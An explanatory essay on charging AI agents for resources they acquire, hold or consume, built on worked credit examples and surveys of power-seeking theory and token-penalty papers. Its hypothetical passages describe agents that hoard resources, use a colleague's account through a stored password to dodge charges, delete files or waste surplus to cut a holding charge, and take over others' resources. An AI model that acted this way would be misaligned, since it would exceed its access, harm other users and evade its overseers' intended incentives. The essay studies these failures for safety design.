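# Penalizing AI agents for acquiring resources and for consuming them

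## Resources an agent holds and resources it uses up

An AI agent is a program that chooses one action after another to pursue a goal its designer has set. Most of what it can do requires resources, such as electricity, money, processor time, machines, or access to other people's files. A designer who wants the agent to finish its task without disturbing much else can penalize it for gaining and keeping resources or for using them up. Penalizing the resources it gains and keeps discourages hoarding, but the agent may still waste resources without being penalized. If the designer penalizes consumption instead, the agent has a reason to avoid waste but may still accumulate a large stock of resources that it never uses.

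### An agent acting in steps

The usual setting for such penalties is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the formal version. At each of a series of discrete time steps, the agent receives some representation of the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and faces a new state. The state has to include everything about the past that still affects the future. The fuel left in a tank and the balance of an account both affect the future, so both belong in the state.

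A penalty is a number that the designer subtracts from the reward. In each step the agent then works with

task reward − λ × penalty

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much one unit of penalty counts against the task. Take a delivery worth 10 points that burns 30 litres of fuel, with a penalty of 1 per litre. At λ = 0.1 the delivery still nets 7 points. At λ = 0.5 it nets −5, and an agent that can earn 0 by standing still will stand still. The choice of λ is a matter of judgment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, read it loosely as the designer's belief about how far the task reward may be wrong.

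The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, and it usually counts later rewards for less. The discount factor γ (Sutton and Barto call it the discount rate) is a number between 0 and 1, and the sum takes the form

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Because the penalty sits inside the reward, it shrinks with delay in the same way. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 that falls due in the tenth step weighs about 3.9 today. A charge that recurs adds up, however. One point per step, forever, comes to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A designer who moves γ therefore also changes how heavily a recurring charge weighs against a single payment.

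The value of a state is the highest average discounted reward that an agent could obtain starting from it. Turner and his co-authors call this quantity attainable utility, and their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes actions that change it. Resources affect it directly, as in Sutton and Barto's example of a robot that collects empty cans and whose battery is either high or low. Searching finds more cans than waiting does, but it drains the battery, and a robot that runs flat while searching loses 3 points and has to wait for rescue. If a search earns 2 points and waiting earns 1, each search has an even chance of taking the battery down a level (from high to low, or from low to flat), recharging takes one step, and γ = 0.9, then the best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. The high state is worth about 13.8 points and the low state about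 12.4. A charged battery is therefore worth about 1.4 points to this robot, even though the robot earns no points simply for having one.

### Why agents gather resources

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly capable AI systems would have reason to amass resources, since resources help with almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state, and the agent's goal assigns a score to the final state of all the regions together. At each step the agent assigns parts of its pool of resources to different regions, and what it assigns to a region determines which actions it can take there. Each region then returns some set of resources, which joins whatever the agent left unassigned to form the next pool.

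An action can involve a resource in several ways. It can use up fuel, use a tool without consuming it, or extract ore from a region where the agent put in only a drill. Technology is also a resource, and its presence makes new conversions possible.

The proofs rest on one premise. Resources only lengthen the list of things an agent can do, and the agent is free to ignore them, so, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares put it, "they are never detrimental". They then define a "cheap lunch": a course of action in one region that gives back everything put into it and at some point yields something extra. Their illustration is a solar panel, which costs energy to build and repays it later. (The formal definition is stricter than the illustration, since it requires every single step to give back all that went in.)

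Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, meaning that nothing there affects its score. If a cheap lunch in the region needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region, though an equally good plan may leave it alone. By the next, stronger theorem, every optimal plan takes the extra resources if they let the agent score better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources. This still holds when the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could affect the score.

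A toy example in the same paper involves both gaining resources and using them up. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and ruins the bit permanently, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. It scores points for 1s in the regions it cares about. If there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region the agent is indifferent to. The agent need not accumulate energy, since it can burn one bit and spend the energy on one flip, which leaves it with as much energy as before and one ruined bit.

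Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone already persuaded by Omohundro. Their agent is a perfect optimizer that stands outside its environment, and they say the model is not suited to working out when a limited, realistic system would start to behave this way. The model is more useful for identifying what a penalty has to do. In it, an agent loses nothing by holding an idle resource, and by spending one it loses only the other uses the resource might have had. Subtracting reward for either holding or spending makes that assumption false.

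### The stock and flow identity

Benson-Tilsen and Soares work with sets of resources, which suits proofs. A charge needs quantities. The stock is the amount of a resource that an agent controls at a given moment, and a flow is an amount that moves during a step. Three flows matter here. Acquisition brings a resource under the agent's control, whether the agent buys it, seizes it or makes it. Return gives a resource back to its earlier holder, still usable. Consumption uses it up, so that the agent no longer has it. With Sₜ for the stock at the start of step t, and Aₜ, Rₜ and Cₜ for the amounts acquired, returned and consumed during the step,

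Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Aₜ − Rₜ − Cₜ

This equation holds by definition, so if the two sides differ, somebody has missed a flow or measured one wrongly. Adding up the steps shows that, over a whole task, the final stock equals the allotment (what the agent received at the start) plus everything acquired, minus everything returned or consumed.

The identity works because resources change by addition and subtraction. *Scheduling*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes on automated planning, contrasts resources with other features of a state in this respect. When a robot moves, its new location replaces the old one, while its fuel goes from f to f minus the amount the trip used.

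The change in an agent's stock over a step is only the net result of the three flows, so an agent that acquires 500 units and consumes 500 shows the same change as an agent that did nothing. The ledger also covers only the agent's own holdings. Money the agent pays to a seller therefore counts as consumed, just as petrol it burns does, even though the seller now has the money and nobody has the petrol.

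### Consumable, reusable and copyable things

Researchers in automated planning distinguished reusable resources from consumable ones long before anyone proposed to penalize AI agents for acquiring or consuming them. In *Planning and Scheduling*, Nau (2009) writes that an action "borrows" a reusable resource and releases it afterwards. If a site has five cranes and two are at work, three remain available, and the number returns to five when the work ends. Using a consumable resource such as fuel permanently reduces the amount available, so Nau describes consuming a resource as equivalent to borrowing it forever. Nau's figures count what is left for others to use, so they fall as the agent's holdings rise. When the agent takes two cranes, the site's level falls from five to three and the agent's stock rises from zero to two.

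The identity fits consumables best. An agent built on a large language model, for example, uses up tokens (the fragments of text that the model reads and writes), paid requests to other software, computing time and money. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes giving each agent a separate budget for every such resource, for instance 100,000 tokens, 50 requests and 5 dollars, and stopping the agent when any one of them runs out. Nothing is added or returned, so the remaining stock is the budget minus consumption to date, and the share used can only rise. The paper opens with the story of a research system of four agents, two of which fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. It ran for eleven days before anyone noticed and cost $47,000, all of it from consuming resources rather than hoarding them.

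Reusable resources fit this distinction well enough if the units are chosen with care. The Edinburgh notes list tools, machines, disk space, helicopters and docks as reusable, and petrol, electricity, processor time and credit as consumable. A processor is therefore reusable, but an hour of its time is consumable and is gone once it passes, whether or not anyone used it. If an agent reserves a machine for a week and leaves it switched off, it has consumed 168 machine-hours if we count hours reserved, and nothing if we count hours used. The designer has to decide which to count before a penalty can mean much. Wear raises a similar problem, because an agent that returns a drill blunt has used up part of it.

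The distinction between holding and consuming resources works poorly for things that can be copied. If an agent copies a customer database, its stock goes up by one, but the company that owns the database still has it. Reading the data does not use it up, so consumption stays at zero however often the agent reads it. Sending the file back changes nothing unless the agent also deletes its own copy, which an outsider may be unable to check. A second copy doubles the count but adds almost nothing to what the agent can do. Passwords and access keys behave the same way, except that whoever issued a key can cancel it, so the agent can lose the resource without returning or consuming anything. The closest category in the Edinburgh notes is the "sharable" resource, which several actions can use at the same time, but that describes use and not duplication. A designer would do better to record whether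 the agent has access to data and credentials than to count units of them.

### Four plans and their ledger

An invented example with a plain consumable shows how far apart the flows can run. An agent has a task to do on a computing cluster that it shares with other users. Credits pay for processing, the agent's allotment is 100 of them, and it can draw more from a common pool. Four plans complete the same task within ten steps and earn the same reward for it:

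- SPEND uses 40 credits in step 2 and takes none from the pool.
- BORROW takes 400 credits in step 1. In step 4 it returns the 400 and uses 10.
- HOARD takes 500 credits in step 1, uses 5 in step 2 and keeps the rest.
- BURN takes 500 credits in step 1 and uses 500 in step 2.

| Plan | Allotment | Acquired | Returned | Consumed | Stock after steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
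| SPEND | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100, 60, 60, 60 | 60 |
| BORROW | 100 | 400 | 400 | 10 | 500, 500, 500, 90 | 90 |
| HOARD | 100 | 500 | 0 | 5 | 600, 595, 595, 595 | 595 |
| BURN | 100 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 600, 100, 100, 100 | 100 |

The stock does not change between step 4 and step 10. Each row satisfies the identity; for example, BORROW gives 100 + 400 − 400 − 10 = 90.

After step 1, the agent holds 600 credits under both HOARD and BURN. One step later, its balance under BURN is back to its allotment of 100, so an auditor who compared only the first and last balances would miss the 500 credits it took and used. Both plans leave the cluster's other users 500 credits short, but under HOARD the agent could return all 500 and have 95 left. Under BORROW, the pool is whole again by the end, though other users go without 400 credits for three steps. Under SPEND, the agent takes nothing from the pool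 but uses eight times as many credits as under HOARD.

The plans rank HOARD, BORROW, SPEND, BURN from least to most credits consumed, and SPEND, BORROW, BURN, HOARD from smallest to largest final stock. HOARD consumes the fewest credits but ends with the largest stock.

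## Charging for resources consumed

A consumption penalty charges an agent for what it uses up, and ignores what it gains, returns or keeps. At each step the designer records how much of each resource the agent consumed, converts the amounts to one unit and adds them up. The total is the penalty, which λ weights as before:

reward in step t = task reward − λ × (w₁C₁,ₜ + w₂C₂,ₜ + …)

Here C₁,ₜ is the amount of the first resource consumed in step t, and w₁ is its conversion rate, for example dollars per token. In the cluster example credits are the only resource, so no conversion is necessary. Suppose the task earns 20 points and λ is 0.1. Leaving out discounting, which would shrink the charges a little without changing their order, the four plans come out as follows:

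| Plan | Credits consumed | Charge | Reward after charge | Credits acquired | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEND | 40 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 60 |
| BORROW | 10 | 1 | 19 | 400 | 90 |
| HOARD | 5 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 500 | 595 |
| BURN | 500 | 50 | −30 | 500 | 100 |

HOARD has the smallest penalty because the formula counts only the 5 credits it used. A fifth plan that took nothing from the pool and used 5 credits of the allotment would also lose 0.5 points. The agent is therefore indifferent between taking 500 credits it does not need and leaving them alone. Raising λ does not help, since it widens HOARD's lead over SPEND from 3.5 points at λ = 0.1 to 35 points at λ = 1.

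### Metering and converting

Metering an agent built on a language model is mostly counting. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) uses three alternative meters. One counts steps, another counts the tokens the model writes, and the third counts its calls to other software.

Money is the obvious common unit for different resources. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds the cost of tokens, at the model provider's rates, to the cost of tool calls, at a set price for each tool. For example, if tokens cost $2 per million and searches cost 1 cent each, a run with 200,000 tokens and 20 searches costs 40 + 20 = 60 cents. *MAO-ARAG* (2025) instead rescales its token costs so that the most expensive workflow, at about 0.06 cents per query, counts as 1, and then adds terms for delay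 and for searching. The rescaling keeps one term from dominating the others, but it makes the number of tokens that count as much as one search depend on the designer's choice of scale.

An agent economizes on whatever the penalty measures. When Lamb and colleagues limited the number of steps, their trained agents packed more software calls into each step, making about 1.9 calls per step with a limit of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a limit of 32. An agent trained on task success alone made about one call per step. The prompt advised all the agents to combine calls, so the penalty taught the penalized agents to follow that advice. Fewer steps may be what the designer wants, but they are poor evidence that the agent used less of anything else.

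### When it pays to acquire

This charge does not apply to an idle reserve, which can be useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault late in the task will require another 150 credits, and that the pool will be empty by then. If the fault occurs, an agent that followed the fifth plan has only 95 credits left and fails the task. An agent that followed HOARD has 595, so it is charged 15 points for using the extra 150 but still collects the 20 points for finishing. The reserve therefore saves 5 points if the fault occurs, which raises the agent's expected score by half a point. This gain is small, but no charge for holding the reserve offsets it.

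Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes the general point that any additional time, security or computing power makes reaching a goal somewhat more likely. The consumption charge does limit how much of a consumable is useful as insurance. At λ = 0.1, the agent could not justify spending more than 200 credits on any single fault to rescue 20 points, so most of HOARD's 595 credits are useless for this task. At λ = 0.2, the limit is 100. The agent still has no reason to return the surplus, and the limit does not apply to a spare machine or a password, which it can use while consuming very little.

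The agent has a more active reason to acquire equipment, since the right machine can lower its future charges. Suppose a job uses 40 credits on the old machine and 10 on a better one, which takes 90 credits to obtain and install. The better machine saves 30 credits per job, so it breaks even after three jobs. If the agent does one job per step and γ = 0.9, it needs four, because later savings are discounted. A larger λ doesn't change the break-even point, since it scales the initial 90 credits and the savings equally, but it increases the agent's gain from doing more jobs after that point.

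*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) introduces a test game with much the same charges. An agent has to open a set of locked doors within a limited number of actions. Examining a door uses one action and drops a randomly chosen key and a fragment, while picking up items uses none. The right two fragments combine into a machine that produces the key to any door on which the agent uses it. With ten doors and a limit of 47 actions, an agent without the machine needs about 29 examinations on average to collect every key, plus 10 actions to open the doors. With the machine, each door takes two actions, one to produce the key and one to open the door. Whether the machine is worth building depends on the number of doors and the number of fragment types.

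Over 180 games each, Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, because it less often combined the right fragments once it had them. The games did not involve training with a penalty, so the result is little evidence of what an agent would learn if every action reduced its reward. But it does suggest that an incentive to acquire equipment can exist for some time before an agent acts on it.

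The charge does restrain acquisition that itself uses resources. An agent that buys a machine is charged for the money it spends and for the electricity the machine uses. If the cluster kept a fee on every credit drawn from the pool, HOARD would use 5 credits plus the fee on 500. It would then cost more than BORROW once the fee passed 5%, and more than SPEND once it passed 7%. Anything the agent can take, find, copy or receive as a gift is still free, apart from the effort of getting it. A holding charge applies to the stock itself, however the agent acquired it.

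### The case for the charge

The strongest practical argument for penalizing consumption is that providers already measure it. They bill by the token and the call, so a designer can compute the penalty from usage records without deciding what an agent "controls" or what its holdings are worth.

Agents also make many unnecessary tool calls. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao et al., 2026) examined 221 attempts by two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 at GAIA, a set of questions that require long chains of searching, reading and computing. It found that in 82.8% of attempts the agent could have dropped at least one tool call or merged it with a neighbouring one, and that 68% of all calls were removable in this sense. Each call also adds to the cost of every later turn, because the text it returns stays in the input and the model processes it again each time. If a search returns 2,000 tokens on turn 3 of a 20-turn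 run, reprocessing them on the 17 later turns adds 34,000 input tokens to the bill, though at a discount if the provider caches repeated input.

The charge does not single out waste, however. It makes the agent stop where the next unit of consumption adds less than its price. If Acc(L) is the chance of a correct answer after L tokens, and each token costs λ, the best length is the one at which

Acc′(L) = λ

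where Acc′(L) is the gain from one more token. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) objects that an agent obeying this rule stops before its accuracy has levelled off. It proposes starting training with a bonus for length and switching to a penalty only when accuracy has stabilized. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) puts the blame elsewhere. It uses the crudest length penalty available, cutting answers off at a limit, and reports output more than 70% shorter with accuracy above all earlier methods. Its explanation is that accuracy fell in previous work because of poor optimization and not because the penalties were too simple. These positions are compatible. The rule implies some loss whenever accuracy is still rising at the chosen length, but the loss is tiny where the curve is nearly flat, and faulty training can add a much larger one.

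### Penalties in training

Developers already use consumption charges, mainly to save money and time. A clear example is the token penalty that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, describe for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For an answer with ℓ reasoning tokens they deduct

min(C_max, k × ℓ / L_norm)

where L_norm is a reference length, C_max is the largest possible deduction, and k is a price that falls exponentially as the user's "effort" setting rises. Moving that setting from 25 to 100 made answers 2.0 to 3.1 times longer on all eight benchmarks tested. On the competition problems of MathArena Apex 2025, average length went from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, at least twice as many tokens bought 1.3 percentage points. Low effort therefore saves tokens almost for free on some tasks and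 at a heavy price on others. The model also reads the effort setting as an instruction, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. Xu and colleagues note a side effect of the cap as well: once an answer is long enough to reach C_max, further tokens cost nothing.

Lamb and colleagues, working at Apple and Oxford, adapted this linear penalty to agents that receive a stated budget B. An agent that consumes C gets 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus the smaller of 1 and C/(2B). An agent that succeeds using exactly its budget therefore earns 0.5, and one that succeeds using half of it earns 0.75. They compared this formula with other designs on Qwen3.5 models, mostly in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code. Averaged over eight experiments, the formula's rate of success within budget was 3.75 percentage points below that of the best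 design at each budget. A simpler rule, with no charge up to the budget and no reward beyond it, was 3.33 points below. Most comparisons used only one training run, so the difference between the two is too small to be conclusive, but it does not suggest that charging from the first unit works better. No design kept every run within budget, so a strict limit still requires a mechanism that stops the agent.

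Ye and colleagues charge for tool calls and multiply where the others subtract. For a correct answer the reward in CARE-PO, their method, is

1 + λ tanh(γₑ(1 − u))

with λ = 0.5. The tanh function keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5, and γₑ depends on an effort tag in the prompt (it is a steepness setting, not the discount factor). The cost u is the number of calls divided by a reference number for that task. Repeated calls count twice, and u also rises if the agent failed to find evidence the task requires. A judge model estimates the reference number before training by reducing a known successful attempt to its essential steps. With γₑ = 1, one more call near the reference number costs about 0.17 on a three-call task and 0.05 on a ten-call task.

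On GAIA's 165 validation questions, the low-effort version of the 27-billion-parameter model cut calls from 10.66 to 5.20 per question, while its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. The 9-billion version cut calls from 8.26 to 3.42, with success almost unchanged at 39.8% against 40.2%. On the simpler questions in 2Wiki, most of which need only two pieces of information, the 9-billion model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%, presumably because there were few unnecessary calls to cut.

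More than half of the 9-billion-parameter model's savings on GAIA came from attempts that had previously hit the 20-call cap, almost all of which had ended in a wrong answer. This is evidence against formulas that charge only successful attempts. *xRouter* (2025), for example, uses the reward success × (K − λC), where K is a fixed bonus and C is the total cost. A failed attempt scores 0 whatever it cost, so the agent has no reason to stop early when it is going to fail anyway.

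A charge can also suppress consumption the agent needs. Ye and colleagues retrained the 27-billion-parameter model with an earlier method, OTC-PO, which measures each attempt against the correct attempt with the fewest tool calls. After 300 training steps, the model had almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes one way a large λ does such damage. Training of this kind compares several attempts at one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When λ is large, the charge can push a correct attempt that consumed a lot below the average, and training then discourages it.

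*Translate-R1* (2026) measures how much a flat charge for tool calls can lower an agent's performance when it needs the tool. Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks in 22 languages and let it call a translator. On question answering in languages with little training data, the model scored 48.7 with a flat charge per call and 74.5 when the charge applied only to questions it had repeatedly answered correctly without help. In widely used languages, where it seldom needed the translator, the flat charge did slightly better, at 82.0 against 80.7. With the conditional charge, the model earned as much reward as an agent with free translation, at 66% of the tool cost.

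These four papers report task success and the tokens, calls or steps consumed. None of them measures what the agents acquired or what they still held at the end. This is understandable for most of the tasks, since an agent answering a question has little to hoard. The results are good evidence that penalizing consumption reduces it, but they don't show whether an agent trained this way would accumulate more if it had the chance.

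### Spending that others pay for

An agent's own figures usually leave out resources consumed on someone else's account. Jayarao and colleagues charged their 4-billion-parameter agent per call, and each call ran a translator with 122 billion parameters. They chose a strong translator to keep translation errors out of the results, and they expect a much smaller one in real use. Still, a count of calls would be the same for either translator. The xRouter formula handles this case better, because C includes the cost of every model the agent calls.

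Even honest accounts of consumption can differ in what they count. Lamb and colleagues' token meter counts only text the model writes, whereas *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) also counts retrieved text in its reported totals. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which is about automatically improving the software around an agent, uses two cost figures. One covers only the model that performs the tasks, and the other also includes calls to a second model that proposes the improvements.

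A consumption penalty gives an agent an incentive to use resources that are not charged to it. Suppose a job takes 300 credits and λ = 0.1. The penalty is 30 points if the agent runs the job on its own account, and zero if it uses a colleague's account, which it can reach with a stored password. Doubling λ doubles this difference. The cluster consumes the same 300 credits either way, but in the second case the agent has also gained access to another account, which the penalty does not count. An agent can also shift work to people. If it asks an office worker to check 300 records, it uses only a few hundred tokens but takes up an afternoon of the worker's time.

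The remedy is to charge for the resources an agent's actions use up, whoever pays for them. If a service is free to the agent, the charge should be what the service costs to run, because a free trial uses as much electricity as a paid subscription. An operator can get the necessary records for its own accounts and for contractors that agree to supply them, but not for a stranger's server. It would have to estimate the charge for the office worker's afternoon.

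## Charging for resources gained and held

A designer who is worried about hoarding can charge the agent for each acquisition as it happens, for the largest stock it ever reaches, or for the stock it has at the end of every step. Over a task of T steps, the three penalties are

acquisition charge = λ × (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T)

peak charge = λ × (largest stock − allotment)

holding charge = λ × (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_T)

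Here Aₜ is the amount acquired in step t. Eₜ, the excess, is the amount by which the stock exceeds the allotment at the end of step t, or zero if it doesn't. None of the formulas contains Cₜ, the amount consumed.

In the cluster example the task again earns 20 points. With λ = 0.01 and no discounting, the four plans come out as follows:

| Plan | Credits acquired | Peak above allotment | Excess summed over ten steps | Reward after acquisition charge | Reward after peak charge | Reward after holding charge |
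|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| BORROW | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| HOARD | 500 | 500 | 4,955 | 15 | 15 | −29.55 |
| BURN | 500 | 500 | 500 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

HOARD's excess is 500 credits at the end of step 1 and 495 at the end of each of the nine later steps, for a total of 4,955. SPEND ranks first under all three charges. HOARD, which did best when the designer charged for consumption, now ranks last or ties for last.

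### Paying once or paying by the step

The designer can compute the acquisition charge from a log of withdrawals alone. Unless the designer deducts returns, the charge counts gross withdrawals, so BORROW loses 4 points even though the agent returns all 400 credits. Once applied, the charge gives the agent no reason to give up what it holds. HOARD and BURN both lose 5 points, although the agent still has 595 credits at the end of HOARD.

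The peak charge gives the same figures for these four plans, but it differs when an agent draws credits repeatedly. An agent that draws 100 credits in every odd-numbered step and uses them up in the next acquires 500 credits in all, while its stock never exceeds the allotment by more than 100. It loses 1 point under the peak charge and 5 under either of the others. The lower charge makes sense if the designer cares mainly about how much the agent could use at once. But once an agent has been charged for a peak, it can return to that level without losing more points. After BORROW's return in step 4, for example, the agent could draw another 400 credits and keep them to the end at no extra charge. The peak charge also requires the state to include the highest stock so far. Otherwise, the same withdrawal would lose the agent 4 points in one run and none in another, and the agent could not tell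 which.

Only the holding charge depends on time. With discounting, a credit held for n steps costs

λ × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

At λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the discounted holding charge totals 0.01 points for keeping the credit one step, about 0.065 for ten steps, and 0.1 for keeping it forever. If a designer set a one-off acquisition charge at 0.1 to match permanent possession, the charge for a one-step loan would be ten times the holding charge.

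However, a holding charge stops when the accounting stops. If the agent draws 500 credits in step 10, it loses 5 points, the same as under BURN, and still has the credits afterwards. The designer can fix this with a closing charge that raises the total charge for each leftover credit to the amount for holding it forever. At γ = 0.9, the agent would then lose 50 points in total for those 500 credits.

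### Getting rid of a surplus

Under the holding charge, BURN beats HOARD by 44.55 points. It also beats BORROW by 7 points, so an agent does better by using up 500 credits after one step than by returning 400 after three. This happens because the stock and flow identity subtracts both returned and consumed amounts, and the charge depends only on the stock that remains. Destroying a surplus therefore lowers the charge as much as returning it would.

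Suppose an agent that has followed HOARD through step 2 has no further use for its 495 excess credits. If it keeps them through step 10, it will lose 39.6 points. It can avoid that entire penalty in step 3 by returning the credits, or by running pointless jobs until they are gone. Since both options avoid the same penalty, any other small difference in points decides between them. If returning credits means filing a request that delays the task and loses the agent half a point, while a pointless job loses it nothing, the agent runs the pointless job. Raising λ does not help, because it increases the penalty avoided by both options equally.

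A price on consumption can remove this incentive. Let h be the price of holding one credit for one step and c the price of consuming one. An agent that cannot return a useless credit will destroy it if

c < h / (1 − γ)

because the right-hand side is the cost of keeping it forever. With h = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, any c above 0.1 is enough to prevent this. At γ = 0.99 the threshold rises to 1 point per credit, and at that price SPEND would lose 40 points for a task worth 20. The designer of a far-sighted agent would therefore do better to lower h. If c stays at 0.1, h has to be below 0.001. When the agent can return the credit, it will do so if the trouble of returning it costs less than both keeping and consuming it.

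Disposing of other resources can do more harm than disposing of credits. An agent charged for holding disk space can reduce the charge by deleting files, including the only copy of a dataset. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists deleting a file as an example of an action that may be impossible to reverse, and calls for extra care with such actions. Its examples of misunderstood tasks include an assistant that deletes all the files on a desktop when a user asks it to clean up, a mistake that a holding charge on disk space would reward.

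The charge also penalizes waiting. An agent with 495 excess credits loses 4.95 points for every step it waits, for instance while it asks someone what to do with them. A designer could suspend the charge while a request is pending, but the agent could then avoid it by always having a request pending.

### Reserves and the allotment

The holding charge limits reserves well. The earlier fault had a 10% chance of requiring another 150 credits. An agent that uses 5 credits of its allotment in step 2 needs a reserve of 55 credits to cover the fault. Suppose it has to draw them in step 1 and the fault, if there is one, comes in step 10. Its excess then adds up to 500 on average over the ten steps, for a charge of 500λ. With no charge for consumption, the reserve adds 2 points to the expected reward (10% of 20), so the reserve is worth having if λ is below 0.004.

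HOARD's 500 credits protect against the same fault as the smaller reserve but incur nearly ten times the charge, so the agent has no reason to take them at any positive λ. The acquisition charge also favours the smaller reserve, but it doesn't depend on how early the agent takes it.

None of the three charges discourages the agent from wasting its original allotment, because they apply only to what it gains beyond that allotment. SPEND uses 40 of its 100 credits and incurs no charge, and it would still incur none if the agent wasted the other 60. The consumption charge has the opposite gap, since it does not penalize hoarding.

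Charging for the whole stock, including the allotment, makes this worse. SPEND's stock is 100 credits at the end of step 1 and 60 at the end of each later step. These sum to 640, so the charge would be 6.4 points. If the agent threw away the remaining 60 credits in step 2, the charge would be only 1 point, so the agent would gain 5.4 points by wasting credits it had been given.

The exemption for the allotment also allows repeated refills. Within each step, an agent could use up its 100 credits and then draw 100 more. Over ten steps it would take 1,000 credits from the pool and use 1,000, but its stock would never exceed 100, so it would incur neither a peak charge nor a holding charge. Even continuous metering would show no excess. The agent would lose 10 points under the acquisition charge, which is a good reason to log withdrawals even if the penalty depends mainly on the stock.

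### When a larger stock means more power

Charging for resources makes most sense if resources give an agent power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Each strategy open to the agent produces a probability distribution over outcomes, and one position is more powerful than another if it allows all the same distributions and more. If we know only that an agent has goals and pursues them rationally, it is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. It is almost certain to do so if that position widens the range in every direction. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power might have this effect, but admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

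His results also imply that an agent may accept a loss or a risk to reach a more powerful position, so a small charge on acquisition will not always deter it. The size of the charge needed is easy to see in the model from Gans (2018), *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In this model, people differ in strength, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. The AI spends resources to gain strength, and it ends up with everything under some conditions, such as when each increase in strength brings in more resources than the AI spent on it.

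We can add an acquisition charge to this model, using invented figures. Suppose the population's strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, everyone holds an equal share of resources totaling 1, and reaching strength s lowers the AI's payoff by s²/4. At strength s, a little more strength brings in resources at a rate of 1 and lowers the payoff at a rate of s/2, which is always less than 1, so the AI continues until it has everything. If the charge cancels 60% of the value of whatever the AI takes, the rate of gain falls to 0.4, and the AI stops at s = 0.8, leaving the strongest fifth of the population alone. In this example, the AI takes nothing only if the charge is at least as large as the value of the resources.

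Many choices cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One set of tools lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others a 1/2 chance. A second set lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving each of the others 1/5. If two outcomes are good for the agent, the first set is better, because ruling out the bad one guarantees a good result, while the second set gives only a 4/5 chance of one. If only one outcome is good, the agent does better with the second set, which gives that outcome a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

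A designer who charges an agent for machines, money and data together has to convert them into one unit first. The conversion rates can reflect market prices or the loss to other users, but no set of rates will measure power for every goal the agent might have.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent would not necessarily pursue resources just because they are useful. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He also points out that the theorems Turner and co-authors published in 2021 are about keeping options open. They only conjectured, for discount factors close to 1, that this leads to accumulating resources at the expense of others.

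Thorstad's main example against counting options is a variation on shutdown. In the original theorems, an agent that shuts down stays in a single state forever, and most ways of assigning rewards to states make it better to go somewhere with more options. Thorstad replaces the single state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards make it better to enter the network and stay there. He concludes that either the supposed danger is easy to remove or counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

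This is a good objection to predicting hoarding from mathematics alone, but a weaker one to the charge, because a designer can take precautions against behaviour that is merely possible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources may become useful to a system as a means, depending on the system and the constraints on it; a charge is one such constraint.

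Agents can also learn to hoard without reasoning that resources would give them power. Thorstad recounts a 2022 experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He thinks more capable systems are less prone to this, and reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rejected the strategy when he described it. That is weak evidence, since a model may act differently as an agent than its answers suggest. A penalty for holding keys might prevent the habit, but only if the agent sometimes has spare keys during training, since otherwise it would never incur the penalty and could not learn from it.

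### What counts as control

Before computing any of these charges, a designer has to decide which resources the agent controls. A reasonable starting point is that an agent controls a resource when it can use the resource for a purpose it chooses without anyone else's approval.

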